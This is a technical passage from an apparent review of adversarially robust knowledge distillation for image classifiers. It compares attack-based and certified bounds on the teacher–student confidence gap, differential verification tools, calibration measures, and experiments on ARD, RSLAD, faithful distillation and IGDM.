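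They conclude that attacks alone cannot settle such comparisons. That is right for near-ties, but the two students were within 0.0015 of each other on all three images after 50 steps, so these cases provide little evidence about larger differences. Increasing the steps from 25 to 50 never changed a value by more than 0.0023. A reasonable rule is to keep doubling the steps and restarts until the average gap rises by much less than the difference that matters to the comparison.

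### Distillation agreement

Lamb and colleagues also measure how often the two networks choose the same class under perturbation. Distillation agreement is the share of test images on which teacher and student predict the same class at every point of the ball:

$$\mathcal{A}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,\#\{x \in \mathcal{D} : c_t(x') = c_s(x') \text{ for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set, and $c_t$ and $c_s$ are the classes that the teacher and student predict. The measure doesn't use true labels, so if both networks assign an image the same wrong class, it still counts as agreement.

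The paper defines the same quantity by taking the images on which the networks agree without perturbation, then removing those for which some perturbation makes them disagree. Equation 8 misprints the condition for removal as $c_t(x') = c_s(x')$, when it should be $c_t(x') \neq c_s(x')$. As printed, the equation would remove every image, since the clean image itself satisfies the equality, and every student would score zero. The paper's earlier definition of a disagreement has the correct sign.

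To estimate agreement, Lamb and colleagues run a 50-step PGD attack that raises the student's cross-entropy against the teacher's predicted class. Any disagreement the attack misses counts as agreement, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true agreement. Because a predicted class has no useful gradient, the attack searches only for points where the student changes its answer and can easily miss points where only the teacher does. An engineer can add a second attack with the roles reversed and count a disagreement found at any step of either attack.

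### Deriving a certificate

For the upper bound, a verifier has to bound each network's probabilities over the whole ball. The ReLUs are the first obstacle. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, its output satisfies

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

The upper limit is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. For the neuron in the previous section whose input ran from −0.2 to 0.8, the line is $0.8z + 0.16$. At $z=0$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.16. The relaxation introduces this error, but it turns every layer into a set of linear constraints, so a solver can find upper and lower limits on the logits. For small networks, Lamb and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver. They report that, in reasonable time, it gives tighter limits than CROWN,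 a method that passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

The softmax function comes next. Dividing its numerator and denominator by $\exp(z_i)$ gives

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_j - z_i)},$$

so a class's probability depends only on how far the other logits lie above or below its own. The probability falls whenever one of these differences rises. If $z_j - z_i$ always lies between $d_{ij}^{\text{low}}$ and $d_{ij}^{\text{high}}$, then

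$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(d_{ij}^{\text{high}})} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(d_{ij}^{\text{low}})}.$$

Having the solver bound each logit difference directly is better than bounding the logits separately and subtracting. Suppose two logits are $s+2$ and $s$, where $s$ varies from −3 to 3. The second is always exactly 2 below the first, but separate bounds of [−1, 5] and [−3, 3] would allow anything from 8 below to 4 above. Lamb and colleagues' formula, as printed, uses the separate bounds.

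The final step compares the two networks. Write $[\underline p_i, \overline p_i]$ for the teacher's interval on class $i$ and $[\underline q_i, \overline q_i]$ for the student's. The teacher's probability can exceed the student's by at most $\overline p_i - \underline q_i$, and the student's can exceed the teacher's by at most $\overline q_i - \underline p_i$. Therefore

$$\delta^* \;\le\; \max_i\,\max\left(\overline p_i - \underline q_i,\; \overline q_i - \underline p_i\right).$$

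As an example, take two classes and suppose the solver has bounded the runner-up's logit minus the top class's logit:

| | Logit difference | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −3 to −1 | 0.731 to 0.953 |
| Student | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0.622 to 0.924 |

The teacher's probability can exceed the student's by at most 0.33 (0.953 against 0.622), and the student's can exceed the teacher's by at most 0.19 (0.924 against 0.731). The certified upper bound on the gap is the larger of these, 0.33. The bound is the same for the other class because each network's two class probabilities add up to one.

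### Why a perfect copy can get a poor certificate

If the student in this example were an exact copy of the teacher, the true gap would be zero. The formula would still give 0.953 − 0.731, or 0.22, because it allows one network to be at the top of its interval while the other is at the bottom. This can't happen when identical networks receive the same input, but the formula doesn't account for the shared input.

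This happens with any pair of networks. The bound is the larger of two numbers, so it is at least their average, which equals the average width of the two intervals. The bound is therefore large whenever the networks' confidence varies widely over the ball, even if they follow each other closely.

The bound can rank students in the wrong order. A student that always gave the top class a probability of 0.842, the middle of the teacher's interval, would get a bound of 0.11, half that of a perfect copy, although it may differ from the teacher by as much as 0.11. Clean-target training pushes students towards constant outputs, so a low certified bound alone doesn't show that a student is faithful. Computing the bound between the teacher and a copy of itself shows how much of a student's bound would remain if the match were perfect.

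An upper bound is still valid, and it is most useful alongside an attack, which gives a lower bound. One student is certainly more faithful than another on an image if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound. On one of Lamb and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images, for instance, the faithful-distillation student's gap was at most 0.375 and the RSLAD student's was at least 0.405. An operator who needs a gap of at most 0.05 can also use the two bounds to sort test images. An image passes if its upper bound is at most 0.05, fails if its lower bound is above 0.05, and is otherwise undecided. At larger radii, Lamb and colleagues' upper bounds approach 1, the largest possible gap, so most images would be undecided or fail.

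### Tracking the difference directly

Differential verification avoids this problem by following the difference between the two networks through every layer. *ReluDiff* explains the idea with the functions $2.1x$ and $2x$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Bounding them separately and subtracting gives bounds of −4.1 and 4.1 on the difference. The true difference is $0.1x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

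For a linear layer, let $a$ be the values entering the first network's layer and $b$ those entering the second's. The difference after the layer is

$$(W_1 a + c_1) - (W_2 b + c_2) = W_1(a-b) + (W_1 - W_2)\,b + (c_1 - c_2).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add what this layer contributes, which is little if the weights are nearly equal. A ReLU does not enlarge the difference, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ always lies between 0 and $a-b$. After a ReLU, $2.1x$ and $2x$ still differ by at most 0.1, whereas bounding each output separately only shows that their difference lies between −2 and 2.1.

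*ReluDiff* proved two identical networks equal in under a second. One general-purpose verifier timed out on this task after several hours, and another could never have finished it. Of 842 properties of small networks, *ReluDiff* proved 745, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) then made the approximations finer.

VeryDiff, the tool from Teuber and colleagues, represents each value as a zonotope, a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1. The two networks share the variables that describe the input, so their common behaviour cancels. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example with two copies of a network that has two hidden units. Subtracting separately computed zonotopes gives an output difference between −1 and 1, while the differential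 zonotope gives exactly zero. (A tighter standard relaxation would halve the first interval but not remove it.)

Teuber and colleagues tested how much this helps by turning off the differential part of VeryDiff. On one set of handwritten-digit networks, where one network of each pair was a pruned version of the other, VeryDiff proved 352 cases with the differential part and 23 without it. α,β-CROWN, the leading general-purpose verifier, proved 175.

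Those proofs allow each output to differ by up to 1.0, and the outputs are logits. An operator needs to know what that means for probabilities. Suppose every logit differs between the networks by at most $\tau$. The log-odds of class $i$ are $z_i - \log\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_j)$, and each of the two parts can change by at most $\tau$, so the log-odds differ by at most $2\tau$. A shift of that size changes a probability most when it is centred on one half, which gives

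$$\delta^* \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau}} = \tanh(\tau/2).$$

A tolerance of 1.0 therefore guarantees only that the confidence gap is below 0.47. The hospital's target of 0.05 would require a tolerance of about 0.10, which is much harder to prove.

Bounding the difference between the two leads works better when each lead is also bounded. In the two-class example above, suppose a differential verifier proves that the teacher's and student's leads never differ by more than 0.5. The worst case is then a teacher lead of 1 and a student lead of 0.5, which give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.622, so the certified gap falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

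### Different architectures and unrelated weights

This method does not suit most distilled students. VeryDiff can pad a narrower layer with zeros, but it needs both networks to have the same depth. Lamb and colleagues' MNIST teacher has five hidden layers of 30 units, while its students have four of 20. Adding a layer that copies its input would give a student the same depth as the teacher, but its weights would still be unrelated to the teacher's.

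The comparison can fail just because the two networks order their hidden units differently. Suppose the teacher's hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the student has the same two units in reverse order, with its output weights swapped to match. The networks compute the same function, but the verifier compares $x$ with $-x$ and finds a large difference in the first layer. Training a student from random weights does not make its units follow the teacher's order.

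In experiments on small networks that classify grains of rice, the differential method typically made the tool over 100 times faster when the differences between the two networks' weights added up to less than 20. The speedup shrank as that total grew, and was also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. The method still helped after moderate retraining. When Teuber and colleagues pruned 21% or 51% of the weights of digit classifiers and trained them further, VeryDiff proved 484 cases with the differential method and 106 without it.

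If the student will need a certificate, this suggests starting it as a pruned copy of the teacher and then distilling with a small learning rate. Teuber and colleagues did not test this directly, since they retrained their networks to recover accuracy, not to match the original on perturbed images.

Other tools accept a wider range of pairs. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) handles networks with different architectures by translating both into one logical formula, and uses distillation as its example. Teuber and colleagues report that general-purpose verifiers now outperform SMT solvers. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to pairs in which one network has polynomial activation functions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the standard language for verification queries, lets a single query refer to several networks, which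 should make it easier to run the same query about a gap in different tools.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, insert zero-valued units where pruning has removed neurons, then prove a weaker guarantee, that the outputs differ by at most a given tolerance on at least a stated share of the ball. Their bound accounts for how much the difference varies. In a one-dimensional illustration it guarantees a share of 0.236, compared with 0.139 from an older inequality. Both are conservative, since direct calculation from the same limits gives 0.78. This guarantee suits random sensor noise but offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one bad point and will look for it in the part of the ball that the guarantee leaves out.

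When bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on whether the difference between two paired neurons is positive or negative, instead of on the sign of either neuron's own input. In a test on 817 problems, this method solved more than splitting on individual neurons did. The test compared one network on two nearby inputs, but the same split would make sense for a teacher and student with matching layers.

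Network size is a bigger obstacle than any of these. The largest networks in Teuber and colleagues' digit experiments have three layers of 1,024 units, while a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 computes over half a million ReLU values per image. For the students in most of the earlier sections, an attack is therefore the only practical way to measure the gap.

### What a bound guarantees about decisions

As the first section explained, a student whose gap is at most $\delta$ must predict the teacher's top class at any point of the ball where the teacher leads by more than $2\delta$. With $k$ for the teacher's top class there and $j$ for any other class, the underlying inequality is

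$$q_k - q_j \;\ge\; (p_k - p_j) - 2\delta.$$

The factor of 2 is necessary. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the teacher outputs 0.55 and 0.45, the student can output 0.50 and 0.50, which is a tie.

If the teacher's lead exceeds $2\delta$ throughout the ball, the student is also robust there. The teacher's probabilities change continuously, so its top class can't change without a tie, which the condition rules out. Both networks therefore predict a single shared class throughout the ball, and the image is certain to count towards distillation agreement.

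Proving a minimum lead for the teacher throughout the ball can be as hard as certifying its robustness, which verifiers seldom manage for attack-trained teachers. Checking agreement on a single incoming image at run time is easier. The inequality also holds with the networks exchanged, so if the image lies in a ball for which the bound has been proved and the student's lead exceeds $2\delta$, the teacher would have chosen the same class. The operator can read the student's lead from its output without running the teacher.

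A loose bound can fail to show that two networks agree even when the intervals used to compute it do. In the two-class example, $2\delta$ is 0.66 and the teacher's lead may be as low as 0.46, so the argument fails. But the student's interval of 0.622 to 0.924 lies entirely above 0.5, so the student always prefers the top class. It is therefore worth checking the intervals directly before concluding that two networks might disagree.

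Teuber and colleagues propose a property between equal classes and equal probabilities. It requires the second network to predict the same class as the first wherever the first is confident enough. If the first network's confidence is at least 0.9, its top logit leads every other by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. A logit tolerance of 1.0 can reduce that lead by at most 2, so it guarantees the same class on these inputs, though it gives almost no useful bound on confidence. On small networks for classifying particle collisions, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this property and α,β-CROWN proved 18. For plain Top-1 equivalence, differential verification instead slightly reduced the number of proofs.

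### Does a faithful student inherit calibration?

Lamb and colleagues argue that a faithful student of a well-calibrated teacher must also be well calibrated. This is plausible for small gaps (see the first section), but it fails under expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration.

Suppose the teacher gives its predicted class a confidence of 0.80 on every image and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student always predicts the same class, with a confidence of 0.81 when that class is right and 0.79 when it is wrong. The gap is 0.01. With ten equal bins, one bin boundary falls at 0.80 and separates the two groups:

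| Student's confidence | Share of images | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 80% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.152 |
| 0.79 | 20% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.158 |

The student's calibration error is 0.31 and the teacher's is 0. With 12 bins, no boundary falls between 0.79 and 0.81, so all the images share one bin with an average confidence of 0.806. The student's error is then only 0.006.

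*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same weakness with a predictor that always outputs one half. Moving its predictions slightly up or down according to the true label raises the expected calibration error from 0 to almost one half. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) adds that this error is hard to estimate efficiently.

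Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring a predictor's average distance from the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. By the triangle inequality, a student within $\delta$ of its teacher is at most $\delta$ further from calibration than the teacher is, so Lamb and colleagues' claim holds for this measure. In the counterexample, the teacher is perfectly calibrated, so the student's distance is at most 0.01.

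The distance is hard to compute, but smooth calibration error is a practical substitute. With $v$ for the predicted probability and $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0), it is

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[w(v)\,(y - v)\right],$$

where the weighting function $w$ takes values between −1 and 1 and cannot change by more than its input does. Without that last condition, $w$ could be 1 at 0.81 and −1 at 0.79, and the result would be 0.152 + 0.158 = 0.31 again. With it, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, and the student's error is 0.009.

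The same condition limits what a confidence gap can do. If a prediction moves by at most $\delta$, then $w(v)$ and $y-v$ each change by at most $\delta$. Neither exceeds 1 in size, so their product changes by at most $2\delta$. Hence

$$\mathrm{smCE}(\text{student}) \le \mathrm{smCE}(\text{teacher}) + 2\delta.$$

This works only if both networks have the same outcome $y$. If $y$ records whether the predicted class was right, it can differ when the networks predict different classes. Measuring each class separately avoids this, because $y$ then records whether the image belongs to that class. The result also applies to perturbed images if the teacher's error is measured on those images.

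Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other measures that avoid the jump. Interval calibration error is the smallest sum of binned error and bin width over all choices of bins, which is 0.026 in the counterexample. Laplace kernel calibration error compares every pair of predictions and gives more weight to closer pairs. With the kernel $\exp(-|v-v'|)$, the student scores 0.031. Both measures may grow with the square root of the gap, so smooth calibration error gives the stronger guarantee when the gap is small. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) also uses smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration. The Brier score, another common choice, changes smoothly too, but it measures accuracy as well as calibration and is above zero even for the perfectly calibrated teacher here.

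Real networks seldom give every image the same confidence, so such extreme jumps may be rare. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) compared binned calibration error with a continuous version on pretrained image classifiers and found that the two gave similar values. An engineer reporting the binned figure can repeat the calculation with several bin counts and shifted boundaries. If the results differ widely, many of the student's confidences probably lie near a bin boundary, and smooth calibration error is safer for comparing the student with the teacher.

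## What the faithful distillation experiments found on small networks

Most comparisons of adversarial distillation report accuracy but not the confidence gap, which Lamb and colleagues measured. They trained students in four ways and tested whether each student disagreed with its teacher near correctly classified images, and whether it was as confident there as the teacher. On CIFAR-10, all three students that trained on perturbed images had a smaller average gap than the one that trained only on clean images. There is weaker evidence that matching the teacher's output on the perturbed image works better than matching its output on the clean image.

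### Four students of a robust teacher

The experiments use robust teachers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had to be small enough for a verifier to handle. The MNIST teacher has about 27,600 parameters and its students have about 17,200, compared with roughly 11 million for a ResNet-18. The compression is also mild, since the MNIST students keep over 60% of their teacher's parameters, while the MobileNetV2 student in the ARD experiments has about 5% of its teacher's.

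On CIFAR-10, the four students differed in more than their targets:

| Student | Target on perturbed images | Weight $\alpha$ | Weight on the true label | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| ARD | Teacher's clean output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| RSLAD | Teacher's clean output | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Faithful distillation | Teacher's perturbed output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

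For standard distillation, $\alpha$ is the weight on matching the teacher's clean output. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

Standard distillation and ARD use the same label weight and weight decay, so comparing them shows what perturbed training images add. RSLAD and faithful distillation also match each other on both settings, which makes them the best pair for comparing the two targets. ARD and RSLAD are harder to compare because the labels, the search and the weight decay all differ.

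Weight decay alone could matter a good deal. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a slightly different weight decay can lower an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than seven percentage points. They also found a difference of about five points between two published training recipes that differ only in weight decay, the attack's starting point and the handling of batch normalization. Their networks were much larger than Lamb and colleagues', and they did not study the confidence gap, but their results suggest that RSLAD's advantage over ARD may not come entirely from its loss.

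### The gap on CIFAR-10

At a radius of 8/255, the average bounds on the confidence gap were:

| Student | Attack lower bound | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 0.388 | 0.983 |
| ARD | 0.317 | 0.910 |
| RSLAD | 0.291 | 0.873 |
| Faithful distillation | 0.245 | 0.864 |

Compared with standard distillation, the confidence gap found by attacks was 18% smaller for ARD, 25% smaller for RSLAD and 37% smaller for faithful distillation. The students ranked in the same order on the certified bounds.

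Even the smallest of these gaps is large for anyone who relies on a confidence threshold. The hospital in the first section acts on its teacher's answers with confidence above 0.9, so it could allow for a gap of at most 0.1, but the faithful student's average gap is at least 0.245. Many images could still have small gaps, but the hospital would have to know which ones.

The bounds do not prove that any student is more faithful than another. The faithful student's certified upper bound of 0.864 is far above the standard student's lower bound of 0.388, so the true averages could in principle be in the opposite order. The ranking therefore depends on the attack working about equally well on all four students.

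For the first-ranked faithful student and the last-ranked standard student to swap ranks, the attack would have to underestimate the faithful student's gap by at least 0.143 more than the standard student's. That seems unlikely, given how little the longest attacks changed the gaps on the three Fashion-MNIST images from the previous section. For the faithful and RSLAD students to swap ranks, the attack would have to underestimate the faithful student's gap by only 0.046 more than the RSLAD student's.

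The evaluation's attack may work less well on the faithful student than on the other three. Faithful distillation trains the student against a search for points where it differs from its teacher, and the evaluation uses a similar search. The faithful student is therefore the most likely of the four to have differences that this kind of search misses. Running the attack for more steps might not reveal them. An attack that uses no gradients, such as a version of Square Attack aimed at the difference between the networks, would be a better check.

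### What perturbed training images add

Standard distillation and ARD give the fairest comparison for this question because they use the same weight on the true label and the same weight decay. ARD searches for perturbed images and trains the student to match the teacher's clean output on them. This reduced the attack-found gap from 0.388 to 0.317, even though the target was not the teacher's output on the perturbed images. A plausible reason is that perturbation changes the standard student's output far more than the teacher's, so keeping the student's output stable brings the two closer together.

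Experiments on larger networks support this explanation. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet teacher into a MobileNetV2 student, using only clean images and no true labels in the distillation loss. The clean accuracies were almost equal, 84.92% for the teacher and 85.6% for the student. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the teacher's accuracy was 56.61% and the student's was 21.69%. The attack therefore fooled the student but not the teacher on at least 34.9% of the test images. The teacher was probably still right on the perturbed inputs that fooled the student, so the two networks would have predicted different classes for them.

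Distillation on clean images alone can evidently pass on most of some teachers' robustness but very little of others'. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, the same procedure gave a MobileNetV2 that kept 38.21% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 44.46%. The attack therefore fooled the student but not the teacher on at least 6.3% of images.

The result also depends on how well standard distillation is set up. Goldblum and colleagues found that the robustness a student gets from clean-image distillation falls quickly as the true label gains weight. On CIFAR-100, where this kind of distillation hardly worked, a MobileNetV2 trained without true labels reached only 25.54% clean accuracy, while one trained with a label weight of 0.05 reached 75.94%. Because its teacher's clean accuracy was 59.9%, the second student must disagree with the teacher on at least 16%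 of clean images.

Lamb and colleagues gave the label a weight of 0.5 in standard distillation, ten times as much. Their standard student is therefore probably less faithful than clean-image distillation could make it, so the 37% reduction may overstate what adversarial distillation achieves. The label weight can't explain ARD's advantage, however, because ARD used the same weight.

### Equal weights in unequal losses

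In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, faithful distillation used $\alpha=1$ and RSLAD used $\alpha=0.5$. This can look unfair, but setting both to 0.5 would not make the losses equivalent, because RSLAD puts the remaining weight on matching the teacher's clean output, while faithful distillation puts it on the true label. The true-label term can itself create a confidence gap.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. There are two classes. The teacher's probability for the correct one is highest on the clean image, at 0.70, and falls to 0.60 at the worst point in the ball. The student is too small to follow the change and gives the same probability throughout the ball. At a temperature of 1, and with a perfect search, the student that minimizes each loss is:

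| Loss | Weight on the true label | Student's probability | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Faithful distillation, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Faithful distillation, $\alpha=1$ | 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The 0.80 in the second row is the same mixture of teacher and true label as in the section on losses. In the third row, the search moves to the point where the student matches the teacher worst, which pushes the student towards the middle of the teacher's range. RSLAD's student stays at the teacher's clean value for any $\alpha$. Faithful distillation has the smaller gap only when its $\alpha$ is above 0.75.

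Lamb and colleagues did train a CIFAR-10 student with faithful distillation at $\alpha=0.5$. At a radius of 4/255, it compares with RSLAD as follows:

| Student, both with $\alpha=0.5$ | Attack lower bound | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 0.226 | 0.497 |
| Faithful distillation | 0.199 | 0.525 |

Faithful distillation still had the smaller attack-found gap, by 0.027 or 12%, even though half its loss weight was on the true label. This handicap makes the result stronger evidence for the perturbed target than the size of the difference suggests. However, faithful distillation did worse on the certified bounds, by almost the same amount.

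RSLAD's own setting of 0.5 probably did not limit it much. When Zi and colleagues varied the balance between the two terms for a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD rose rapidly until the perturbed term had as much weight as the clean one, then stayed around 55.9%. They measured robustness, not the confidence gap. Still, more weight on the perturbed term would only bring RSLAD's student closer to the teacher's clean output, and the teacher's own drift would still cause error.

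### Clean target or perturbed target

On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, the attack found the smallest average gap in the RSLAD student, not the faithful one. Both methods used $\alpha=0.5$, so faithful distillation again had the true label in its loss and RSLAD did not. If the teacher's output hardly changes within the ball, the label is the main remaining difference between the methods, which would favour RSLAD. Training a faithful student on Fashion-MNIST with $\alpha=1$ would test this explanation.

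In Lee and colleagues' random-noise test of a larger network on CIFAR-100, the AdaAD student, which learned from perturbed targets, stayed closer to its teacher than the RSLAD and ARD students did. Random noise is a weak test of the worst case, so this result supports the ranking but doesn't confirm the size of the differences.

The perturbed target probably produces a more faithful student when the loss contains no true labels and the teacher's output changes noticeably within the ball. The theory predicts this, and the CIFAR-10 attack results are consistent with it. But the direct evidence is a difference of 0.046 on one dataset, and no experiment has changed the target while keeping everything else fixed. Training both students with $\alpha=1$ would come close, but separating the effect of the target from that of the search would also require a student trained with the joint search and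 the clean target.

### Whether faithful students are easier to certify

Lamb and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give little support to their claim that faithful distillation increases verifiability. At 8/255, the faithful student's certified bound is only 0.009 below RSLAD's, and at 4/255 with equal weights it is 0.028 above.

The reversal at 4/255 has at least two possible causes. The certificate is better for students whose confidence varies little over the ball, and RSLAD trains for this constancy. The true label in the faithful student's loss may also have pushed that student towards larger logits, which tend to give wider intervals. The result shows that a student can have a smaller attack-found gap but a worse certificate.

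The certificates are also too loose to be useful to an operator. The best of the four bounds at 8/255 is about 0.62 above its attack result, and the true average could be anywhere between the two. Even RSLAD's bound of 0.497 at 4/255 would allow a student confidence of 0.46 when the teacher's is 0.95. From 12/255, the bounds approach 1 and are useless.

The students' ranking by certified bound may mostly reflect how much their outputs vary, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the attack results.

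### How many images and how many training runs

The CIFAR-10 robustness figures appear to come from a small sample of test images. They are all whole percentages, as they would be for 100 images. They also do not fit the stated test accuracies. For example, one robustness figure is 74.0%, but the stated test accuracy is 60.48%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so the two were probably measured on different sets of images.

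This is an inference, and a random sample of 100 images does not explain the figures very well. If a network's true accuracy were 60.48%, its accuracy on such a sample would be 74% or more only about four times in a thousand. The sample may have been smaller or may have contained unusually easy images. With 100 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about five percentage points, so small differences in robust accuracy between these students mean little.

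If the gaps come from a sample of the same size, their averages are uncertain too. Suppose the gap varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average over 100 images then has a standard error of 0.015, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.021. The difference of 0.143 between standard and faithful distillation would be nearly seven standard errors, so sampling error would be unlikely to explain it. The difference of 0.046 between RSLAD and faithful distillation would be about two standard errors, and the difference of 0.027 at 4/255 only slightly more than one.

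A paired comparison would be more precise, because every student can be tested on the same images. If one student's gaps on four images are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 and another's are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, the two ranges mostly overlap, but the second student is more faithful on every image. The spreads that Lamb and colleagues report measure how much the gap varies between images, so they don't show how consistently one student is more faithful than another.

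Those spreads also don't measure how much the results would vary if someone trained the same student again. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks' accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a radius of 0.007 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 1), a verifier could prove that the prediction stayed the same for 54.3% of the test images on average, but this share had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks.

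This variation came from the networks themselves, so more test images would not have removed it. When Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation above 0.96. On a second dataset, of photographs of frost on Mars, the networks varied less and the correlation between halves was much weaker.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the confidence gap. Le and Cao used ordinary training, without attacks, and the variation was largest where certification was about to fail. The average share of certified images fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference between two networks could change whether many images were certified. The confidence gap has no pass-or-fail threshold like this. Adversarially trained networks can also be far more consistent. *Annealing Self-Distillation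 Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with accuracies between 52.28% and 52.80% under a 100-step PGD attack.

Nobody has measured how much the confidence gap varies between training runs for these students. If the variation is below 0.01, the advantage of faithful distillation over RSLAD at 8/255 is real. If it is around 0.05, the order of those two could be due to chance, though the advantage over standard distillation would probably remain. An engineer could find out by training each student five times and measuring the gap with attacks alone, since networks this small train quickly and most of the computation goes into the certificates.

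## Larger networks: matching the teacher's input gradients and the gap that remains

No verifier can bound the confidence gap of a ResNet-18 in a reasonable time, so the evidence on networks of that size comes from attacks and averages. Lee and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using students trained to match their teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs. An input gradient describes how an output changes when each pixel changes slightly. If two networks agree on an image and have the same gradients there, they also nearly agree on the images around it, as long as both networks are close to linear.

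### How IGDM matches gradients without computing them

Their method is the Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM), a loss term that an engineer can add to ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD or ordinary adversarial training. It relies on the expansion

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + J\delta + R(\delta),$$

where $J$ contains the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel, and the remainder $R(\delta)$ is the error of the linear approximation. For the three robust teachers in the section on searches, this error was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output's size under random noise. It also stayed small while a ResNet-18 went through adversarial training or ARD, but grew steadily during ordinary training. The approximation is therefore usable throughout adversarial distillation.

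Subtracting the expansion at the opposite point, $x-\delta$, gives

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) = 2J\delta + R(\delta) - R(-\delta).$$

Subtracting $R(-\delta)$ from $R(\delta)$ cancels the clean output. It also cancels most of the curvature if the function is smooth, because the curvature contributes equally to both. If this difference is the same for student and teacher, then $J_S\delta \approx J_T\delta$.

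For each batch, training works as follows:

1. Find $\delta$ with the base method's own search.
2. Run both networks on $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$.
3. Subtract each network's output at $x-\delta$ from its output at $x+\delta$.
4. Penalize the discrepancy $D$ between the two differences, and add this penalty to the base method's loss.

At epoch $e$ of $E$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \frac{e}{E}\,\alpha\,D\big(f_S(x+\delta)-f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta)-f_T(x-\delta)\big).$$

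Lee and colleagues used the KL divergence for $D$ and found that L1 and L2 distances worked about equally well. Output differences are not probabilities, so the KL version first applies a softmax to them. Adding IGDM to AdaAD lengthened training by only about 6%, because AdaAD's search already takes most of the time.

Training on a single perturbation $\delta$ matches the gradients only in the direction of $\delta$. For example, an output that depends on two pixels might have gradient (2, 1) in the teacher and (1, 2) in the student. If $\delta$ is (0.1, 0.1), both outputs rise by 0.6 between $x-\delta$ and $x+\delta$, so the IGDM loss is zero. If $\delta$ is (0.1, −0.1), the teacher's output rises by 0.2 and the student's falls by 0.2. Lee and colleagues rely on $\delta$ changing throughout training to match the gradients in many directions.

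IGDM also doesn't penalize a constant offset. If the student's output is too low by the same amount at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$, the differences still match, and only the base loss can correct the error. AdaAD's base loss already matches the teacher at $x+\delta$, so adding IGDM amounts to matching the teacher at $x-\delta$ as well. IGDM adds more to ARD and RSLAD. Their clean targets don't change with the perturbation, so the student learns how the teacher responds to perturbations only through IGDM.

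### Bounding the distance to the teacher

Subtracting the student's expansion from the teacher's and applying the triangle inequality gives

$$\|f_T(x+\delta)-f_S(x+\delta)\| \le \|f_T(x)-f_S(x)\| + \|(J_T-J_S)\delta\| + \|R_T(\delta)\| + \|R_S(\delta)\|.$$

Lee and colleagues leave out the two remainders, so their version is an approximation that holds for small perturbations. It separates the disagreement on the clean image, which the base loss reduces, from the disagreement that the perturbation adds, which IGDM reduces.

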